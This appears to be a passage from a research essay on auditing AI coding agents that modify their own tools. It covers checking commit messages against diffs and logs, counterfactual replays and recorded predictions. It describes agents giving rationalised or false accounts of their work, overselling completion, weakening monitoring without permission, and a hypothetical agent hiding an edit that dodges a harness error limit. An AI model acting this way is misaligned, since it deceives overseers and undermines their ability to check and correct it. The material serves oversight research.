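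According to Šekrst's summary, Korbak and colleagues thought monitoring could also become less useful, for example if training rewards reasoning for how it looks or if new kinds of model reason without words. A deployment gate might create similar pressure without any training. If reviewers reject a change when its reasoning reveals a bad motive but approve the same change when it doesn't, the prompts and skills that survive may be those that produce reasons that look harmless.

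### Small edits and long rewrites

None of these experiments involved an agent rewriting its own tools, and most used short questions, so applying their results to self-modification is an inference. If the results do apply, they suggest that an agent's stated reason for a small edit is more likely to be a rationalisation than its plan for a long rewrite is.

Suppose the contract agent changes the time limit in its search tool from ten seconds to five. It can choose the number without writing anything down, and speed, cost or consistency with another tool would each explain the change equally well. If the agent later gives one of these reasons, the edit would look the same whether or not that reason was the cause.

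Unlike changing a number, building the index requires the agent to work out how to convert the contracts into text, where to store the result and how a query will read it. Each step relies on earlier ones, and the agent probably can't keep track of them all without writing them down. If the agent noted that the archive contained only text files when it also contained scans, its code would probably reflect that mistake. An investigator can therefore give these notes more weight than a one-line reason for changing a number.

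However, those notes mainly record how the agent built the index. Whether to replace the search tool is a yes-or-no decision, much like the tool calls that Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict before any reasoning. The agent could decide to replace the tool because of the time limit, then write hundreds of lines of accurate reasoning about how to build a faster one without giving the time limit as its reason.

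A long rewrite also contains small choices that the agent may not explain. Wang and colleagues found no false claim behind the defect in about a third of the failed attempts they examined, and some of those defects arose only while the agent was editing. In version 42, the agent could have reasoned carefully about 59 of the 60 changed lines and written nothing about the one that skips slow documents.

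## Checking stated reasons against the recorded actions

Even if a commit message is a rationalisation, it may contain claims that an auditor can check. The message for version 42 of the contract agent was "Index contracts to speed up search". An auditor can ask three questions about it.

The description only partly matches the diff, because it mentions the index but not the line that skips slow documents. The stated reason matches the events before the change, since the log contains many searches that took forty seconds. The diff and the log record only what happened, so they can't show whether the agent would have kept the old tool if searches had been fast, and the auditor has to test that with an experiment.

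A reason that fails either of the first two checks is suspect. One that passes both may still not be why the agent acted, because an agent that writes its reason afterwards can pick one that fits the diff and the log.

### Descriptions that don't match the diff

Most of the evidence on descriptions comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project with a title and description for reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests written by five coding agents. They scored each description from 0 to 1 on whether its length suited the amount of code changed (30% of the score), whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed (40%) and whether its wording fitted the type of task (30%). They treated a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 (1.7%).

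The score is a rough proxy. The researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand and found that 74% of those the score flagged were real mismatches, and that it flagged 55% of all the mismatches in the sample. If those rates held for the whole set, the true share of mismatches would be about 2.4%. They may not hold, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the full range of scores.

The researchers also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches into eight types. In the most common type, at 45.4%, the message described changes that the diff didn't contain. Another 22.0% of the messages left out significant changes, as version 42's did, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate.

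Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch between description and code, and 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Some of Copilot's pull requests may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Gong and colleagues still found a gap after controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but a bad description may be a sign of bad code rather than the reason for the rejection.

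### Why average similarity looks reassuring

The results of two studies that draw on the same public collection of pull requests seem much more positive. Both studies turn texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found an average similarity between description and diff of 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, where 1 is the maximum. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026), agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's (0.72 against 0.68), but agents' descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88).

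These averages are compatible with rare, serious mismatches. If 1.7% of descriptions scored only 0.5 and the rest scored 0.94, the average would still be above 0.93. Ogenrwot and Businge also studied only merged pull requests, which leaves out most of the mismatched ones.

A bigger problem is that similarity scores mostly reflect whether two texts are about the same subject. "Skips scanned contracts" and "includes scanned contracts" would probably get nearly the same scores. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their scores may not capture factual correctness. When Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model as a detector, it flagged 60% of all pull requests. In the hand-labelled sample, only 8% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches.

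### How well models detect a false message

A language model that reads the message and the diff together does better. For *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took commits with accurate messages and had models falsify some of the messages, for instance by naming the wrong file, changing "add" to "remove" or giving a different purpose. Six open-weight models flagged 86% of the false messages on average, but they also flagged 36% of the accurate ones. If 1.7% of the messages in a history were false, the models would correctly flag about 15 of every 1,000 commits and wrongly flag about 356.

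False statements of purpose were among the hardest to catch, which isn't surprising, because the same sixty lines can serve several purposes. The paper also describes a 2018 commit to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, that added a component with a hidden backdoor for stealing Bitcoin keys. The commit message described a routine update, and nobody noticed the backdoor for months.

Giving the model the log as well appears to help a great deal. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 419 reports that agents had written about their work, along with the records of that work and guidance on common kinds of false claim. The model scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to sound and unsound reports, about 13 points higher than it did with a one-line request.

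When a weaker model checks agents' claims against their logs, it can pass many that are unsupported. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader found unsupported. A firm that automates this check should therefore have someone review a sample of the verdicts, including the passes.

### Claims that the work is complete

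False claims are much more common in work reports than serious mismatches are in pull requests. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. In one conversation, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist before anything needed them. But the code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment, so the user got the same errors.

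A single unsupported sentence about a test is enough to include a report in the 37%, while the 1.7% covers only gross mismatches with the diff. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) counted only severe cases, such as blatant and persistent ones. It found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions from the public dataset that Yang and colleagues used, and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. In the sessions of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, the rates were 0.1% and zero.

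Another experiment, in assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, examined when agents notice that something is missing after a refactor, which is meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. The researchers removed one check from a finished refactor of real production code, then gave agents the code and the log of the session that had supposedly written and approved it. A hidden test failed until the agent put the check back.

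| What the agent had to verify | Sessions in which it restored the check |
|---|---|
| Code moved to new files | 36 of 36 |
| A rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule | 11 of 11 |
| A 693-line rewrite | 2 of 17 |
| A 2,782-line rewrite | 8 of 74 |

Agents that missed the omission often declared the work complete. This may be because they compare old and new code piece by piece, which works only if each old check has a visible counterpart. The second row fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate it, because the tests used different code and different numbers of models, with twelve on the longest rewrite and three on the moved code. In 23 of the 74 sessions on the longest rewrite, the missing piece was a new fix rather than old behaviour, and no agent restored it.

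If the result carries over to agents that change their own tools, the claim that "nothing was lost" is believable when an agent has moved a tool but weak when it has rewritten one, as in version 42.

### Leniency towards one's own work

The assay researchers had first wanted to know whether agents trust their own earlier reports that a task is done more than a teammate's, but they couldn't tell from their sessions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had found that ten models were lenient toward their own work. Each model rated a piece of code or an action, either in a new conversation or straight after producing it.

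In one test on code, a model in a new conversation ranked a correct patch above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the request to rate the patch came as a follow-up, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for correct ones. In another test, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the project.

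The effect depended on the code appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Allowing more reasoning didn't reliably help. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are more than a year old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Avoiding the bias takes little work, because the harness only has to copy the diff and the log into a new conversation. The bias matters more as agents do more of the reviewing. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers can easily miss the problem, since a monitor may look reliable when tested on code it didn't write and then judge its own code too leniently.

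### An audit of one commit

Suppose the contract agent commits sixty changed lines with the message "rewrote the date parser because it failed on leap years". A date parser turns text such as "29 February 2024" into a form a computer can sort. The auditor has the version history and a complete log.

The auditor first checks whether a test failed before the edit. The log shows that at 9:12 a test rejected the date 29 February 2024 and that the agent began editing at 9:20, so the failure could have prompted the edit. If the log had shown no earlier failure, the agent might still have spotted the fault while reading the code, so the auditor would check whether it had opened the file.

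A reviewer who stops at the first event that fits the message can miss other possible reasons for the change. At 8:50, the harness had warned that it would disable any tool that raised more than twenty errors in an hour, and the parser had already raised eighteen. The risk of the parser being disabled is just as good a reason for a rewrite, but it isn't in the message.

The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for the log for this check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 5,851 sessions with the agents' closing reports and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done. *AgentLogs* (2026), a public dataset with step-by-step logs of 635,886 sessions on GitHub, would let researchers measure how often stated reasons match earlier events.

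Next, the auditor checks what the diff does by running both parsers on the same dates, including 29 February in 1900, 2000 and 2024. A correct parser rejects the 1900 date, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and accepts the other two. If the new parser still rejected 29 February 2024, the change would have failed at its stated purpose, whatever the motive. In this case, the new parser handles all three dates correctly.

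The auditor then removes each part of the diff in turn and reruns the leap-year test. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Hu, 2026) applied this method to 7,660 successful agent runs. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the parts of an agent's code could be removed without making the tests fail, and 89% of those unneeded parts changed how the program behaved. When agents audited their own diffs, they found only 36% of the unneeded code.

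In the invented commit, the leap-year test needs only nine of the sixty lines. Most of the others tidy the code, but one part makes the parser return a blank instead of raising an error when it can't read a date. The limit on errors, rather than leap years, explains that change.

### Replaying the run without the reason

To find out whether the agent acted because of the failing test, the auditor restores the agent as it was before 9:12, with the same model, memory and files, and replays it several times. The auditor leaves the leap-year fault in place for half of the replays and repairs it with the smallest possible fix for the rest. Forging a passing result instead would be less reliable, because the agent might run the test again.

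The replay has to start before the agent first writes that it will replace the parser, because that sentence would influence everything the agent does afterward. Other traces of the fault, such as an employee's complaint or a memory note, also have to be removed. If the original session involved a person, the replay needs another source for that person's replies. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses a simulated user when it replays recorded coding sessions with different agents.

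One replay is weak evidence, because a model's output varies between runs, even at a temperature of zero. Suppose the agent would rewrite the parser 60% of the time whether or not the test failed. A single replay without the failure would have a 40% chance of ending without a rewrite, and the auditor would wrongly take this as confirmation of the message. If the replay did end in a rewrite, it would show only that the agent sometimes rewrites the parser when the test hasn't failed.

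The remedy is to run many sessions that differ in only one respect. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes a study by Xinya Du that did this. Across 855 sessions, Du kept the model and tasks the same and changed only what Claude Code was told about its output, for example that the output would become training data for a new model. Du graded the work directly instead of relying on Claude's word for whether the code worked.

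For the date parser, twenty replays with the failing test and twenty without might come out in any of these ways:

| Rewrites with the failure | Rewrites without it | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The failure made most of the difference, as the message implies |
| 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 | The failure probably contributed, but the agent often rewrites the parser without it |
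| 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | The agent would probably have rewritten the parser anyway |
| 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The replays don't reproduce the original decision, so they can't test the reason |

Even the second result is fairly weak, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

The replays also give a rough answer about the original run. If the agent rewrites the parser with probability p₁ when the test fails and p₀ when it passes, then

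share of rewrites that depended on the failure ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the agent rewrites the tool in 16 of 20 runs with the failure and 2 of 20 without it, at least (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8, or about 88%, of the rewrites made with the failure depended on it. If the counts are 16 and 9, the minimum is 44%. The auditor can therefore estimate how likely it is that the original rewrite depended on the failure, but can't be certain that it did.

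The third result, 16 against 15, is ambiguous. The failing test may have had no influence, or it may have been one of two reasons, each sufficient on its own. To tell these apart, the auditor runs two more sets of replays with the error limit switched off. If the agent still rewrites the parser when the test fails but almost never when it passes, either reason was sufficient, and the agent gave one of them in its message. If rewrites become rare even when the test fails, the limit was the cause and the reason in the message was a rationalisation.

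Krentsel and colleagues measured a cost of 44 cents per issue for Exo on coding work. At that rate, forty replays would cost just under $18. The auditor's time to set them up would cost far more, so replays make the most sense after an incident or for changes to permissions, logging or the gate. Replays also require the original model, which the provider may have retired.

### Predicting the effect before the change

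An agent can make its reasons easier to test by recording, before a change goes live, what the change should do. "Contracts signed on 29 February will get a date, and no other contract's date will change" is a better entry than "Improves date handling", which is compatible with almost any result. If the harness writes the prediction to an append-only log, the agent can't change it afterwards to fit the outcome.

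The entry also needs a check date, which depends on how often the relevant case comes up. A claim about faster searches could be checked after a day of normal use, but the firm could wait years for a new contract dated 29 February. Running both parsers overnight on the archive of 9,000 contracts would be much quicker. That date is one day in 1,461, so the archive should contain about six such contracts if signing dates are spread evenly. The same run would test the second half of the prediction and might reveal contracts whose dates had gone blank.

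A correct prediction is evidence that the agent understood what its change would do, but not that it made the change for the reason it gave. If the contract agent had built its index only to get around a time limit, it could still have correctly predicted that searches would take less than a second. Predictions are most informative when two possible reasons imply different results. A change meant to fix leap years should alter about six dates, whereas one meant to avoid the error limit should also reduce errors from unreadable dates.

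Manifund's *assay agents that cannot act off the record*, a fundraising page for a project apparently unrelated to the refactoring study, describes a harness that blocks any action without a recorded prediction. The harness grades every prediction against what happened and stores the results in a hash chain. An agent using this harness succeeded at 24 of 25 games on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Requiring predictions is therefore compatible with strong performance, at least in games. The outcome of an action in a game is usually visible at once, while the effects of a new date parser may take much longer to appear.

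### Reading the diff before the explanation

The reviewer reads the diff before the commit message, writes down what the diff changes and what each change might be for, then checks the message for omissions. A reviewer who reads "failed on leap years" first will probably look for the leap-year fix, find nine sensible lines and approve the commit. Without the message, the reviewer has to work out what all sixty lines do, including the part that returns blank dates. Reading the diff first is a sensible but unproven precaution, and it takes longer, especially with large rewrites.

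A model can do some of this checking. Pham and Ghaleb measured how well commit messages fitted the code by having one model write a new message from the diff alone, then comparing it with the original. A gate could do the same with a stronger model in a new conversation, and have it list the factual differences instead of calculating a similarity score. A person would then read only the commits where the two messages conflicted.

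When part of a diff has no explanation, it is more useful to send the commit back for the agent to split in two, each with its own reason and prediction, than to ask for the missing explanation. Asking may only produce another rationalisation. Once the commit is split, the reviewer can approve the nine lines for leap years and reject the change involving blank dates.
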